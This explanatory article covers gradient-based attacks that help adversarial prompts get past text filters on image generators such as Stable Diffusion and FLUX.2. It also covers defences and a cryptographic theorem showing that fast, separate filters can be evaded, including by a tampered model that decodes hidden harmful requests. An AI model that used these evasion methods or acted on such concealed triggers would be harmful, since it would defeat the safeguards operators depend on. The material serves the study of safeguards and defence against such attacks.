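# Gradient-based attacks on the text filters of image generators, and the defences against them

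## How image generators read a prompt and where safety checks are placed

A text-to-image generator makes a picture from a written description, called the prompt. Companies that offer these generators often add a prompt filter, which reads the prompt and can block it before the generator starts work. A gradient-based attack uses a model's gradient to guide a search for an adversarial prompt, which is altered wording that passes the filter but still makes the generator produce what the filter should have blocked. The gradient measures how the model's output would change if each number in its input changed slightly, and anyone who has the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) can compute it.

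Such wording can exist because the filter and the generator are usually separate models, which turn the same text into numbers in different ways. Stable Diffusion, a generator with openly published weights, is the natural example. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, reviewed the research up to June 2024 and found that most attacks and defences focused on Stable Diffusion.

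### From words to numbers

The sample prompt in CompVis' *Stable Diffusion v1-1 Model Card* is "a photo of an astronaut riding a horse on mars". A tokenizer first splits this prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with its number in a fixed vocabulary. A common word such as "horse" usually becomes one token, while a rare or misspelt word breaks into several.

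The text encoder then turns the tokens into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a token or a whole prompt. Version 1 of Stable Diffusion uses the encoder CLIP ViT-L/14, which OpenAI trained to match images with their captions. McCormick (2022) describes the result as a table with a row of 768 numbers for each word, though strictly each row represents a token. The row for "mars" depends on the words before it as well as on "mars" itself.

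*High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021) describes the research design behind Stable Diffusion. In that design, the text encoder, which interprets the prompt, is trained together with the image-making network. Stable Diffusion instead uses CLIP, already trained, as its text encoder and leaves it unchanged. The two parts are publicly available from different sources, so anyone can obtain the text encoder without the rest of the generator. For example, a university notebook, *Stable Diffusion Deep Dive*, loads the tokenizer and text encoder from OpenAI's public release and the image-making network from CompVis's.

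After this step, the generator no longer uses the words of the prompt. For example, sample code in the model card for *FLUX.2-dev*, a newer generator from Black Forest Labs, sends the prompt to a text encoder on another computer, receives embeddings in return and passes only the embeddings to the image-making part.

### From noise to picture

Stable Diffusion is a diffusion model, which makes an image by removing noise step by step, guided by the prompt's embeddings. It works on a compressed version of the picture, called the latent image. A separate network, the autoencoder, reduces height and width by a factor of eight and stores four numbers at each position, so a colour picture of 512 by 512 pixels (786,432 numbers) becomes a grid of 64 by 64 by 4 (16,384 numbers).

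Developers add random noise to latent images and train the network to predict that noise from the noisy latent, the step number and the caption's embeddings. To generate an image, the system starts from pure noise, then repeatedly estimates the noise and removes some of it. Hugging Face's *Diffusers documentation*, which covers a widely used software library, gives 50 steps as the default. The decoder, the other half of the autoencoder, then expands the finished latent into pixels in a single pass.

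The embeddings enter at every step through a mechanism known as cross-attention:

$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

The network computes $Q$ from the latent image, and $K$ and $V$ from the prompt's embeddings. Multiplying $Q$ by $K$ scores how relevant each token is to each region of the picture. Dividing by $\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the length of each row of $Q$ and $K$, keeps the scores in a moderate range, and the softmax turns them into weights that add up to one. Each region then receives a weighted mixture of the rows of $V$, so a region that is turning into an animal can draw mostly on the row for "horse".

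Left at that, the picture tends to follow the prompt only loosely. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, gave the remedy that most later systems adopted, which is to estimate the noise twice, with and without the prompt, and exaggerate the difference. In its common form the formula reads:

$$\tilde{\epsilon}=\epsilon_\theta(z_t,\varnothing)+s\,\bigl[\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c)-\epsilon_\theta(z_t,\varnothing)\bigr]$$

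Here $z_t$ is the noisy latent image at step $t$, $c$ is the table of embeddings for the astronaut prompt and $\varnothing$ stands for an empty prompt. The network $\epsilon_\theta$, with weights $\theta$, estimates the noise with the prompt as $\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c)$ and without it as $\epsilon_\theta(z_t,\varnothing)$. The guidance scale $s$ multiplies the difference in brackets, which is the prompt's contribution, and $\tilde{\epsilon}$ is the estimate that the program uses to clean the latent. At $s=0$ the prompt has no effect, at $s=1$ the formula reduces to the ordinary estimate with the prompt, and above 1 it pushes the image further towards the prompt than the network alone would. Ho and Salimans write this as $(1+w)\,\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c)-w\,\epsilon_\theta(z_t,\varnothing)$, so $s=1+w$, and Stable Diffusion's default of $s=7.5$ corresponds to $w=6.5$.

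One network can make both estimates because the developers blank out the caption for a random share of training examples (10% for versions 1-3 and 1-4 of Stable Diffusion). Stronger guidance makes images match the prompt more closely but reduces their variety. An older method steered the image with the gradient of a separate image classifier, which Ho and Salimans noted could be interpreted as a gradient-based adversarial attack on that classifier. *Generative Models* (2026), a textbook, lists OpenAI's DALL-E 2, Google's Imagen and the Stable Diffusion series among the systems that adopted classifier-free guidance. Some newer models, including FLUX.2 [dev], are trained to produce the guided result directly, so they don't need the second estimate.

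Guidance matters for safety because it amplifies whatever the embeddings carry, including content that a person or a filter would not find in the words of the prompt.

### Three places for a safeguard

CompVis warn that Stable Diffusion's training data contains adult material and that the model is unfit for use in products without additional safety mechanisms. Developers can add these at three points. A prompt filter acts before generation. Developers can also alter the generator itself, for instance by concept erasure, which changes the weights so that the model no longer depicts a chosen subject. Finally, an image checker inspects the finished picture before the user sees it. Zhang and colleagues divide safeguards into external ones, which detect or correct a malicious prompt before it reaches the generator, and internal ones, which modify the generator's parameters or features.

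Stable Diffusion has a simple image checker of its own. The code was undocumented, so *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter* (2022) reconstructed how it works from the public repository. The checker uses CLIP's image encoder to turn the whole image into one embedding, then compares this with 17 fixed embeddings, each representing a sensitive concept. It compares them by cosine similarity, a measure of how closely two lists of numbers point in the same direction. If the similarity to any concept exceeds that concept's threshold, the program discards the image. The checker also has a separate set of "special care" concepts, and if the image is close to one of these, it lowers the thresholds for the 17 sensitive concepts.

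Commercial developers combine several safeguards. For FLUX.2, Black Forest Labs removed several kinds of sexual material and known child abuse material from the training data, fine-tuned the model repeatedly to suppress certain concepts, and supplied input and output filters. The licence for the open-weight version, FLUX.2 [dev], requires whoever runs it to use filters or manual review. Hosts can add their own protections. NVIDIA's *black forest labs / flux.2-klein-4b* page, for example, lists an NVIDIA guardrail among the components its terms cover.

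Jin, Weng and colleagues, in *JailbreakDiffBench*, a benchmark for attacks and defences, describe a complete system as a prompt checker $C_p$, a generator $D$ and an image checker $C_i$. Each checker returns 1 for "safe" and 0 for "harmful". Their own function for the pipeline returns only a 1 or a 0, but a small change makes it return what the user receives:

$$F(p,z)=\begin{cases}D(p,z) & \text{if } C_p(p)=1 \text{ and } C_i(D(p,z))=1\\ \text{refusal} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

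The prompt is $p$, and $z$ is the random noise from which generation starts. The system computes $D(p,z)$ only after the prompt has passed $C_p$, so a blocked prompt uses almost no compute, whereas the image checker can act only after the compute-intensive generation is finished. Because $z$ changes from run to run, the image checker can accept one image and reject another generated from the same prompt. Changes inside the generator replace $D$ with a different function rather than adding a condition to the formula, and they work even without a checker.

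Jin and colleagues count an attack as successful only if the prompt passes both checkers and the picture is harmful and matches the original forbidden request. An adversarial prompt that gets past $C_p$ has met only one of these conditions. Other studies require only that the prompt pass the prompt filter, so an attack success rate is hard to interpret without knowing which definition the study used.

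### What each kind of prompt filter reads

The simplest prompt filter is a word list. It compares the characters of the prompt with a set of forbidden terms and ignores context, so it blocks harmless sentences that contain a listed word and lets through harmful ones that do not. Its main advantage is speed. The list that Jin and colleagues tested took about a millisecond per prompt, but it caught only a small share of the harmful ones.

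A trained classifier takes the whole sentence into account, including word order and context, so it can classify the same word as safe in one prompt and unsafe in another. It is usually a small BERT-type language network that developers fine-tune on prompts people have labelled safe or unsafe. But the classifier has its own tokenizer and embeddings, and it learned the boundary between safe and unsafe from examples that may look nothing like an adversarial prompt. Classifiers of this type in the benchmark took between 17 and 31 milliseconds.

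Developers can also give the prompt to a general language model, with instructions on what to block and optionally a few worked examples. The model's wide knowledge lets it recognise allusions and euphemisms that no list contains, but it is slower. Llama-Guard-3, a safety model from Meta, took almost 1.4 seconds per prompt. The moderation services of Microsoft, Google and OpenAI also check the text independently of the generator. Jin and colleagues treat these services as a separate category, but they differ in who operates them.

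Some detectors read the generator's own text embeddings. *Responsible Diffusion* (Wei, Yuan and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the safety of diffusion models, describes one that looks for blacklisted concepts in a learned space built on top of the text encoder. Its operators can add or remove concepts without retraining it. If $E$ is the generator's text encoder, a detector of this kind computes its verdict on a prompt $p$ from $E(p)$, the same numbers that steer the picture. A conventional classifier computes its verdict from $E'(p)$, where $E'$ is its own encoder. Two prompts can be close together under $E$ and far apart under $E'$, so some wording can steer the generator towards forbidden content while the classifier labels it harmless. The embedding-based detector closes this gap, but a developer who replaces the generator's encoder has to rebuild or retrain the detector.

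### Levels of access

An attacker with white-box access has the model's weights and can use them to compute gradients. An attacker with black-box access sees only the model's answers, and so must submit prompts and learn from the results. The function above may reveal very little this way, because a bare refusal does not show which check failed. Wei and colleagues add a grey-box level for attackers who can extract the network's intermediate outputs while it removes noise, but not its weights. They call the black-box setting the hardest and most realistic, and note that white-box conditions are common among open-source models.

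Attacking a prompt filter is largely pointless for someone with full white-box access, because a person who runs the whole system at home can delete the filter. Black Forest Labs' *Capable, Open, and Safe* (2026) acknowledges that people can run open-weight models without appropriate safeguards, in some cases on consumer hardware, and that a developer cannot recall every copy once a weakness is found. Adversarial prompts matter when the user cannot delete the safeguard, either because it is in the model's weights or because someone else operates the filter.

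An attacker with only black-box access computes gradients on a different system and hopes that the resulting prompt also works on the target. An adversarial prompt is said to transfer when it works on a system other than the one it was made for. In practice, access is often mixed. A service may keep its filter and image-making network secret but use a text encoder that anyone can download. An outsider then has white-box access to the part that interprets the prompt and black-box access to everything else.

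### From CLIP to full language models

How well a prompt made for one image generator works on another depends partly on whether the two share a text encoder, and encoders have changed considerably since the first Stable Diffusion. That model used CLIP, which learned from image captions, and its weaknesses were consistent with that training. CompVis lists illegible lettering, poor results in languages other than English, and trouble with arrangements as simple as a red cube on top of a blue sphere. Stability AI's Stable Diffusion 3 series kept CLIP and added T5-XXL, a much larger encoder that Google trained only on text.

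More recent generators use full language models, often ones that can also read images. Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.2* (2025) announcement describes a 24-billion-parameter vision-language model from the French company Mistral, coupled to a rectified flow transformer, a close relative of the diffusion model. FLUX.2 [klein] 4B, a smaller version released in January 2026, uses a different encoder. NVIDIA lists its components as a Qwen3 language model, from the Chinese company Alibaba, and an image-making transformer. Each has about 4 billion parameters, so about half of the system's parameters are used to read the prompt.

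*SeFi-Image* (2026), which introduced a generator in June, uses the language part of Qwen3-VL to encode prompts, citing its ability to handle long prompts, counting, spatial relations, and Chinese as well as English. The generator joins the internal states of several layers into at least 6,144 numbers per token, eight times as many as CLIP supplied to Stable Diffusion.

The older design can still do better, however. In the tests of *i1* (2026), another generator from June, encoders of the T5Gemma family, a modern descendant of T5, outperformed Qwen3-VL. The gap remained after the researchers copied a technique from the generator Qwen-Image. This technique wraps the user's prompt in a fixed instruction to describe colours, shapes and positions, then discards the instruction's embeddings. The user's own words still receive different embeddings, because the encoder reads them together with the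 instruction.

These were the encoders in use in late 2025 and the first half of 2026, and newer products have since appeared. Black Forest Labs published *Introducing FLUX 3.1 Image* on 3 December 2026. The company offers to license FLUX weights to businesses that want to run and adapt the models on their own machines, so outsiders can also have access to a commercial generator's weights. Published research on attacks lags behind these changes. A prompt that exploits a peculiarity of CLIP is not guaranteed to work on a generator that uses Mistral's or Alibaba's language model as its encoder, and a low success rate there could reflect the change of encoder rather than the strength of the filter.

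## What a gradient reveals about the effect of a word

Developers train neural networks by computing gradients with respect to the weights and then adjusting the weights. The same calculation can also measure how the output responds to changes in the input, which is the relevant use for prompts. A small classifier that sorts film reviews into favourable and unfavourable illustrates this.

### A worked example

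The classifier represents each word by an embedding of only two numbers, and a review's score is the sum of its words' contributions. With weights $w=(2,-1)$, a word with embedding $e=(e_1,e_2)$ contributes

$$w\cdot e=2e_1-e_2$$

A positive total means a favourable review. The gradient of the score with respect to a word's embedding lists how fast the score changes with each of the embedding's two numbers. Here the gradient is $(2,-1)$, so raising the first number by 0.1 adds 0.2 to the score, and raising the second by 0.1 subtracts 0.1.

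Let "superb" have the embedding $(1,0)$ and "decent" the embedding $(0.6,0.1)$. Replacing "superb" with "decent" changes the embedding by $(-0.4,0.1)$, so the score changes by

$$2\times(-0.4)+(-1)\times 0.1=-0.9$$

This is exact because the score is a weighted sum. People who build such linear models often debug them by multiplying each weight by its input. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) describes the gradient as the natural counterpart of those weights in a deep network.

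Most classifiers report a probability rather than a raw score. The logistic function, $\sigma(s)=1/(1+e^{-s})$, turns any score $s$ into a number between 0 and 1. If the review's other words cancel out, its score with "superb" is 2 and its probability of being favourable is 0.881. The slope of the logistic function at that point is $0.881\times(1-0.881)$, or about 0.105. Multiplying the slope by the change in score, $-0.9$, gives a predicted fall of 0.094, to about 0.786. But the new score is 1.1, which gives a probability of $\sigma(1.1)$, or 0.750. The actual fall is therefore 0.131, and the gradient underestimates it by more than a quarter.

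The error arises because the gradient follows a straight line that touches the curve at a score of 2, while the curve itself bends away. A second term, half the curvature multiplied by the square of the change in score, recovers most of the difference:

| Replacement for "superb" | Change in score | Gradient estimate | Estimate with curvature | True probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point halfway to "decent" | −0.45 | 0.834 | 0.825 | 0.825 |
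| "decent" | −0.9 | 0.786 | 0.754 | 0.750 |
| Neutral word at (0, 0) | −2 | 0.671 | 0.511 | 0.500 |

Halving the step cuts the gradient's error to about a quarter, from 0.036 to 0.009. For the neutral word the error is 0.171, almost half of the true fall.

### Checking the estimate

A real network has too many layers to calculate the gradient by hand, so a program does it by backpropagation. The program runs the network forwards on the text, then works backwards from the output, combining the rates of change of successive layers. One backward pass gives the gradient for every token in the text.

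Wu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution*, used this to find which tokens in a language model's solution to a problem had most affected its grade from a second model. They define the influence $I_i$ of token $i$ as the change in the grade when a neutral token takes its place:

$$I_i=R(E)-R(E_{i\leftarrow\varnothing})\;\approx\;\nabla_{e_i}R(E)\cdot(e_i-e_\varnothing)$$

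Here $R$ is the grade, $E$ the embeddings of the whole text, $e_i$ the embedding of token $i$, and $e_\varnothing$ that of the neutral token. $\nabla_{e_i}R(E)$ is the gradient of the grade with respect to $e_i$. Computing the exact influence takes an extra run of the grading model for each token, or 500 extra runs for a text of 500 tokens. The approximation on the right takes one forward and one backward pass for all the tokens together.

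Wu and colleagues warn that the estimates can be noisy, and they keep the original grade as a baseline so that a few bad estimates cannot dominate training. A model trained with their method averaged 53.8% on seven mathematics benchmarks when the neutral token was a padding token, but 50.3% when it was the token that marks the end of a reply, which is not neutral to a model that grades answers.

*When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) measured how large such errors can be. The experiments replaced the output of single components, such as attention heads, inside language models and compared the true effect with the gradient's estimate. Across 14 combinations of model and task, the average error for the five most influential components ran from 7% to 69% of the range of true effects. One attention head in GPT-2, a small language model from OpenAI, ranked 27th by the gradient's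 estimate but 7th by true effect. Adding the curvature term usually helped, as it does for the film review. But on one task with unusually large changes, it raised the error from 22% to 47%, and only splitting the change into five smaller steps reduced it, to 18%. These experiments changed internal components rather than words, but the approximation is the same.

Some of the worst errors in gradient estimates occur where a function is flat. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of an output that rises steadily from 0 to 1 as the input goes from 0 to 1, and then stays at 1. At an input of 2 the gradient is zero, so the input appears to have no effect, yet setting it to 0 would lower the output from 1 to 0. The logistic function also flattens at high and low scores, and so does the softmax that sets attention weights. *AtP* (2024) found that straight-line estimates were particularly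 poor for the softmax and so overlooked components that mattered.

Sundararajan and colleagues proposed a remedy called integrated gradients, which averages the gradient along the straight line from a neutral baseline to the actual input and multiplies it by the distance between them. The contributions of all the inputs then add up to the full change in the output. For "superb", the average slope between scores of 0 and 2 is 0.1904, and multiplying it by 2 gives the true difference of 0.381. The method takes 20 to 300 runs of the network.

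Measuring a few effects exactly and using them to correct the other estimates can take less computation. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) did this in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*. The method works because many of the errors on a single prompt lie in the same direction. In the film classifier, for example, the logistic function bends downwards at every positive score, so the gradient gives too high a probability for any replacement that leaves the score positive. The researchers measured a small sample, shifted the unmeasured estimates by the sample's median error, and used the rest of their measurement budget on the largest estimates. The error was up to 26% lower than when they used the whole budget on the largest estimates.

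More elaborate methods still need checking. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of ways to divide a prediction among its inputs, concludes that every method rests on assumptions, such as what counts as a neutral input. It cites a comparison of six methods in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Running the model on the changed text is a simple way to test the effect of a single replacement.

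### Why text is harder than images

The first row of the table gives the most accurate estimate, but nobody can use it. The classifier can compute a probability for the point halfway between "superb" and "decent", $(0.8,0.05)$, but no word has that embedding. A vocabulary contains tens of thousands of tokens, each at a single point in a space of hundreds or thousands of dimensions, so almost every point in that space corresponds to no token.

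This problem is much smaller for images. A program can make each pixel slightly lighter or darker and still have a valid picture, often one that looks unchanged. Each adjustment is small enough for the gradient to be fairly accurate, and many small adjustments can add up to a large effect. Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025) point out in *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models* that the smallest possible change to a text is to swap one token for its nearest neighbour. That change may be far too large for a straight line to be a good approximation. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) makes the same objection to gradient methods in general, which measure sensitivity to tiny changes when the changes people actually make are larger.

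The nearest token may also have the wrong meaning. *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification* (Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow, 2016) describes a film-review classifier in which "bad" was among the ten nearest neighbours of "good". The classifier had started as a language model, and the two adjectives occur in the same grammatical positions. Restricting substitutions to similar embeddings therefore does not guarantee that a sentence keeps its meaning. *Robustness in Both Domains* (Abad Rocamora, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier attack on text models that changed the meaning of the sentence in 56.5% of cases. Changing even one letter can produce a different word, and an image generator will then draw a different object.

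Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues (2021) showed in *Prompt Waywardness* that points in embedding space correspond only loosely to readable text. They kept GPT-2's weights fixed and tuned a short sequence of embeddings, added to each film review, to make the model classify the review correctly. They also required these embeddings to lie close to those of an unrelated text, such as the instructions for a different task. Accuracy averaged 91.9% across 62 such texts, compared with 92.4% without the requirement. Translating the tuned embeddings into their nearest words would have recovered the unrelated text almost exactly and revealed nothing about what the embeddings did. The effect was stronger in larger models.

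The experiment shows that a model's response to a point in embedding space can have little to do with the words nearby. It used embeddings that no user could type, so it does not show that an equally effective sentence exists. A search guided by gradients favours tokens for their effect on the output, whether or not they form a sentence, so the result is often gibberish. The 2024 survey by Zhang and colleagues found that most attacks on image generators added a meaningless word or rewrote the whole prompt, changes that a defender can easily detect.

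### What defenders use gradients for

Developers use gradients to find out which words led to a model's decision. If a classifier rates a film review as favourable because of the director's name, its accuracy on familiar films will not carry over to new ones. In a more serious example from Rauba and colleagues, a language model's legal advice depended on the name of the person involved, which should have been irrelevant. They had no access to the model's weights, so they replaced each token with near neighbours. Because the model's answers vary even when the question stays the same, they compared many answers from before and after each replacement. A developer who has the weights can first estimate each token's effect with one backward pass, then repeat runs only for the tokens that look suspicious.

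A list of influential words also needs testing, usually by deleting words according to their scores and observing how the output changes. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (January 2026) identifies a flaw in one version of this test, in which a word's score sets its chance of staying in the text. A method that gives every word a high score keeps more of the text, so it can look more accurate than it is. The paper corrects for this by controlling how much information remains.

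Gradients can also locate the part of an input that carries an attack. In *Localize and Neutralize*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied images altered to make a vision-language model follow hidden instructions. Such a model divides an image into tokens, much as it does text. Masking most of the image's tokens made little difference to the attack, but masking a few particular ones stopped it. Their defence uses a gradient to find those few tokens and masks them before the model replies, which reduced the attacks' success rates to nearly zero.

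They used the gradient of the model's internal state instead of their first idea, the gradient of the first word in the reply. When the attacker's chosen reply starts with the same word as the model's normal reply, for example "I", the first word's gradient mostly reflects ordinary language and reflects little of the attack. Choosing which quantity to take the gradient of therefore matters as much as the calculation, because a precise gradient of the wrong quantity can fail to measure the attack's effect.

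Before release, developers can search for weak points the way an attacker would. The survey by Zhang and colleagues describes a gradient-based search on Stable Diffusion that used harmless prompts and found four prompt patterns which led the generator to draw the wrong thing. A pattern is more useful to developers than a single failure because they can test for it and correct it throughout the model.

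Finally, developers can train a model on the worst cases they find. Miyato and colleagues did this with IMDB film reviews. At each training step, they used the gradient to find the small shift in a review's embeddings that would most harm the classifier's prediction, and trained the classifier to resist it. The best version used the shift that changed the classifier's output most, whatever the correct answer, so it could also learn from 50,000 unlabelled reviews. Its error rate was 5.91%, against 7.39% for ordinary training, or about 370 fewer mistakes on 25,000 test reviews. Random shifts helped less, because in a space with many dimensions a random direction is almost at right angles to the gradient and hardly affects the output.

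Miyato and colleagues did not present this as protection against attackers. The shifted embedding "does not map to any word", so the classifier was trained on inputs that no attacker could submit. Their result is evidence that worst-case inputs are useful for training, but a defence needs worst cases made of real text. Abad Rocamora and colleagues trained CLIP's text encoder on such cases.

### The two demands on an adversarial prompt

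The film example has one model and one output to change. Some attacks on image generators are nearly as simple, because they aim only to make the picture differ from what the prompt describes. But an adversarial prompt for a filtered generator must get the prompt filter to classify it as harmless and still make the generator produce the forbidden subject.

Either demand is easy to meet alone. A prompt about a bowl of fruit passes the filter but produces fruit, and a plain request for forbidden material would produce it if there were no filter. Random characters may well pass the filter, but they are unlikely to produce any particular subject. The demands conflict because developers train both the filter and the generator to respond to what a prompt means. If that training succeeds for both, any wording that conveys the forbidden subject to the generator also conveys it to the filter.

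An attacker therefore needs wording that the two models respond to differently, which can exist when each model has its own embeddings. If a second film classifier had identical embeddings for "superb" and "decent", replacing "superb" with "decent" would lower the first classifier's score by 0.9 and leave the second's unchanged. The first classifier's gradient would not reveal this difference, because a gradient describes only the model it was computed from.

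## The case that a separate text filter can never be complete

A complete text filter would block every prompt from which the generator makes a forbidden picture. Some researchers argue that a filter separate from the generator will always miss some of these prompts, even if the developer keeps adding newly found ones to its training examples. A filter could catch them all by blocking every prompt, so the argument concerns only filters that also let nearly all harmless prompts through.

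### Two readers of one text

A typical classifier and CLIP learned from different collections of text, so nothing in their training would make them respond the same way to strings that were rare in either collection. There are a great many such strings, since a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about $10^{94}$ prompts of 20 tokens. A developer can label only a tiny fraction of these, which leaves the rest for an attacker to search.

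More training does not always correct a text filter's errors. Suppose two prompts have the same embedding under the classifier's encoder $E'$ but different embeddings under the generator's encoder $E$, and only one leads to a forbidden picture. Any classifier that works from $E'$ classifies both prompts the same way, however it is trained, so it must be wrong about one of them.

A larger filter with a richer encoder would make fewer mistakes of this kind, but the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser and her colleagues argue that no practical filter can be large enough to prevent them all. Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) describes their reasoning. Operators want filters that are smaller and faster than the model they protect, so the filter has less computing power than the model. If working out what a text means takes more computation than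 the filter can do, training it on more examples will not help. In an experiment from October 2025, the filters on the chatbots Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok let through disguised requests that the models behind them could decode.

### The theorem of Ball and colleagues

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch, Goldwasser and colleagues, 2025) proves a theorem about language models based on the gap in computing power.

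The theorem assumes a source of harmless prompts, $G$, with plenty of random variety, like the users of a popular chatbot. A language model $M$ answers the prompts. While training the filter, its designers may send the model prompts and study the replies, but the filter has no access to the model's weights or architecture. The filter must also run much faster than the model. Ball and colleagues defend this speed requirement by pointing out that the owner of an equally capable filter could use it in place of the untrusted model, and would then have to make the filter itself safe.

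For every such $G$ and $M$, the theorem establishes that there exist a source of adversarial prompts $G'$, about as fast as $G$, and a modified model $M'$ with these properties:

- Given a harmful request, $G'$ produces an innocent-looking prompt, to which $M'$ responds almost exactly as $M$ would respond to the request itself.
- On prompts from $G$, $M'$ almost always behaves exactly like $M$.
- No sufficiently fast filter can reliably tell the prompts of $G'$ from those of $G$.

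The last property has a precise form. Let $C_p$ be the prompt filter, which returns 0 when it blocks a prompt $p$. Then

$$\Bigl|\Pr_{p\sim G'}[C_p(p)=0]-\Pr_{p\sim G}[C_p(p)=0]\Bigr|\le\delta$$

The first probability is the share of adversarial prompts that the filter blocks, and the second is its false positive rate. The security parameter $\lambda$ sets the size of the numbers in the proof, and the bound $\delta$ shrinks as $\lambda$ grows. If the false positive rate is 1% and $\delta$ is 0.1 percentage points, the filter blocks at most 1.1% of adversarial prompts. A filter that blocked nearly all adversarial prompts would also have to block nearly all harmless ones.

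"Sufficiently fast" is a strong condition. If the model can do about $t$ steps, the theorem covers filters that take far fewer than $t^{\varepsilon}$ steps, for some fixed $\varepsilon$ between 0 and 1. For example, if $t$ is a million and $\varepsilon$ is 0.5, the filter must take far fewer than 1,000 steps. The theorem doesn't cover a filter that does half as much work as the model.

### How the proof works

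The proof relies on time-lock puzzles. Ananth and Lin (2026), in *Quantum Time-Lock Puzzles in the Quantum Random Oracle Model*, define these as puzzles that hide a message so that recovering it takes much more sequential computation than making the puzzle did. Using many computers at once does not help. Ball and colleagues use the original design, which Rivest, Shamir and Wagner published in 1996. The solver has to compute

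$$f(n,r)=r^{2^t} \bmod n$$

Here $n$ is the product of two secret primes, $r$ is a random starting number, and "mod $n$" means the remainder after division by $n$. The obvious method is to square $r$, take the remainder, and repeat this $t$ times. Each squaring needs the result of the one before.

Whoever made the puzzle knows the primes and can take a shortcut. Let $n=7\times 11=77$, $r=2$ and $t=10$. Squaring $r$ ten times modulo $n$ gives 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16, 25, 9, 4 and 16. The puzzle's maker can instead divide the exponent $2^{10}=1024$ by $(7-1)(11-1)=60$, keep the remainder, 4, and compute $2^4=16$, which is the same answer. When the primes are hundreds of digits long, nobody knows a practical way to find them from $n$, so the solver has to do all the squarings.

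In the proof, the solution to a puzzle is the key to an encrypted harmful request. A program that writes varied text chooses randomly among possible next words, and $G'$ uses the bits of the puzzle and the encrypted request to make those choices. Because these bits look almost exactly like random ones, the text looks like ordinary output from $G$. The modified model $M'$ recovers the bits from the text, solves the puzzle and follows the request. A filter could also recover the bits, but it can't run long enough to solve the puzzle, and the unsolved puzzle looks random.

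### Stronger filters, rewritten prompts and outputs

Ball and colleagues also proved results for other kinds of filter. A "polynomial-time" filter is one whose running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, which is the usual definition of efficient computation.

| What the filter does | Main assumption | Filters covered |
|---|---|---|
| Blocks prompts | Repeated squaring has no shortcut without the primes | Much faster than the model |
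| Blocks prompts, when attacker and model share a secret key | One-way functions exist | All polynomial-time filters |
| Blocks prompts, when the model has a public key | Public-key encryption exists | All polynomial-time filters |
| Rewrites prompts, when attacker and model share a secret key | Watermarks can survive the rewriting | All polynomial-time filters |
| Blocks outputs | Repeated squaring has no shortcut without the primes | Even some that run longer than the model |

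A one-way function is easy to compute and hard to reverse. The results that use keys need weaker or more familiar cryptography than time-lock puzzles, and they cover much more powerful filters. But they apply only if the model is set up to help the attacker, as it might be if someone had tampered with it before release.

The result on rewriting concerns filters that paraphrase a prompt instead of rejecting it. If a hidden watermark in the prompt survives every change the filter may make, a model can detect it and produce harmful output. But Ball and colleagues acknowledge that fully provable watermarking has not yet been achieved.

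The result for output filters uses a function called the harmfulness oracle, which assigns each output a level of harm. The oracle represents an output's consequences in the world, and neither the model nor the filter can consult it during use. For every model and oracle, Ball and colleagues construct a modified model and a modified oracle. The modified model's outputs are harmful according to the modified oracle, but no efficient filter can distinguish them from the original model's outputs. The modified model only has to create a puzzle, which is quick, and the modified oracle solves it. A filter can therefore have more computing time than the model and still fail.

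This has little bearing on most image checkers. Ball and colleagues note that output filters are trivial to build when harm is easy to recognise. They have in mind harder cases, such as a business plan that quietly excludes certain clients, whereas nudity or gore is visible in the picture itself. An image checker can still make mistakes, but the theorem gives no reason to think they are unavoidable.

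### The cryptographic discoveries of late 2026

The main theorem assumes that there is no fast way to factor $n$ into its primes, or to shorten the squaring without knowing those primes. Ball and colleagues say that nobody has proved that the squarings are unavoidable.

The closest published result concerns RSA, an encryption system whose keys are also products of two primes. *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that the agents and the cryptographers working with them found a cheaper way to factor 1024-bit keys, but that keys of 2048 bits or more remain secure. This does not affect the theorem, which describes what happens as the numbers grow, and anyone making a puzzle can choose a larger $n$.

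An unpublished discovery is harder to assess. OpenAI and Anthropic announced in December 2026 that they had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, but they did not name the algorithms. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre also declined to name them, but confirmed that the discovery was valid and concerned algorithms in current use.

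CNA's *Google, Mozilla move to ditch widely used cryptographic standard after NSA warning* reports that the two companies have begun to abandon P-256, an elliptic-curve standard that several cryptographers distrust. Even if they are right, the main theorem stands, because P-256 depends on a different problem from factoring. A fast factoring method would remove the support for the theorem's proof, but not for the results that assume only one-way functions or some form of public-key encryption.

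Cryptographers have also built time-lock puzzles on lattices, using a version of Learning With Errors, the problem of solving equations that contain small random errors. Ball and colleagues leave open whether their theorem can use these puzzles, because the proof needs a puzzle that looks like random bits. The Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) describes a new quantum attack on some structured lattices, whose regular patterns make them more efficient. Other findings in the same work strengthened the case for unstructured lattices, so the theorem might still be able to use puzzles built on those.

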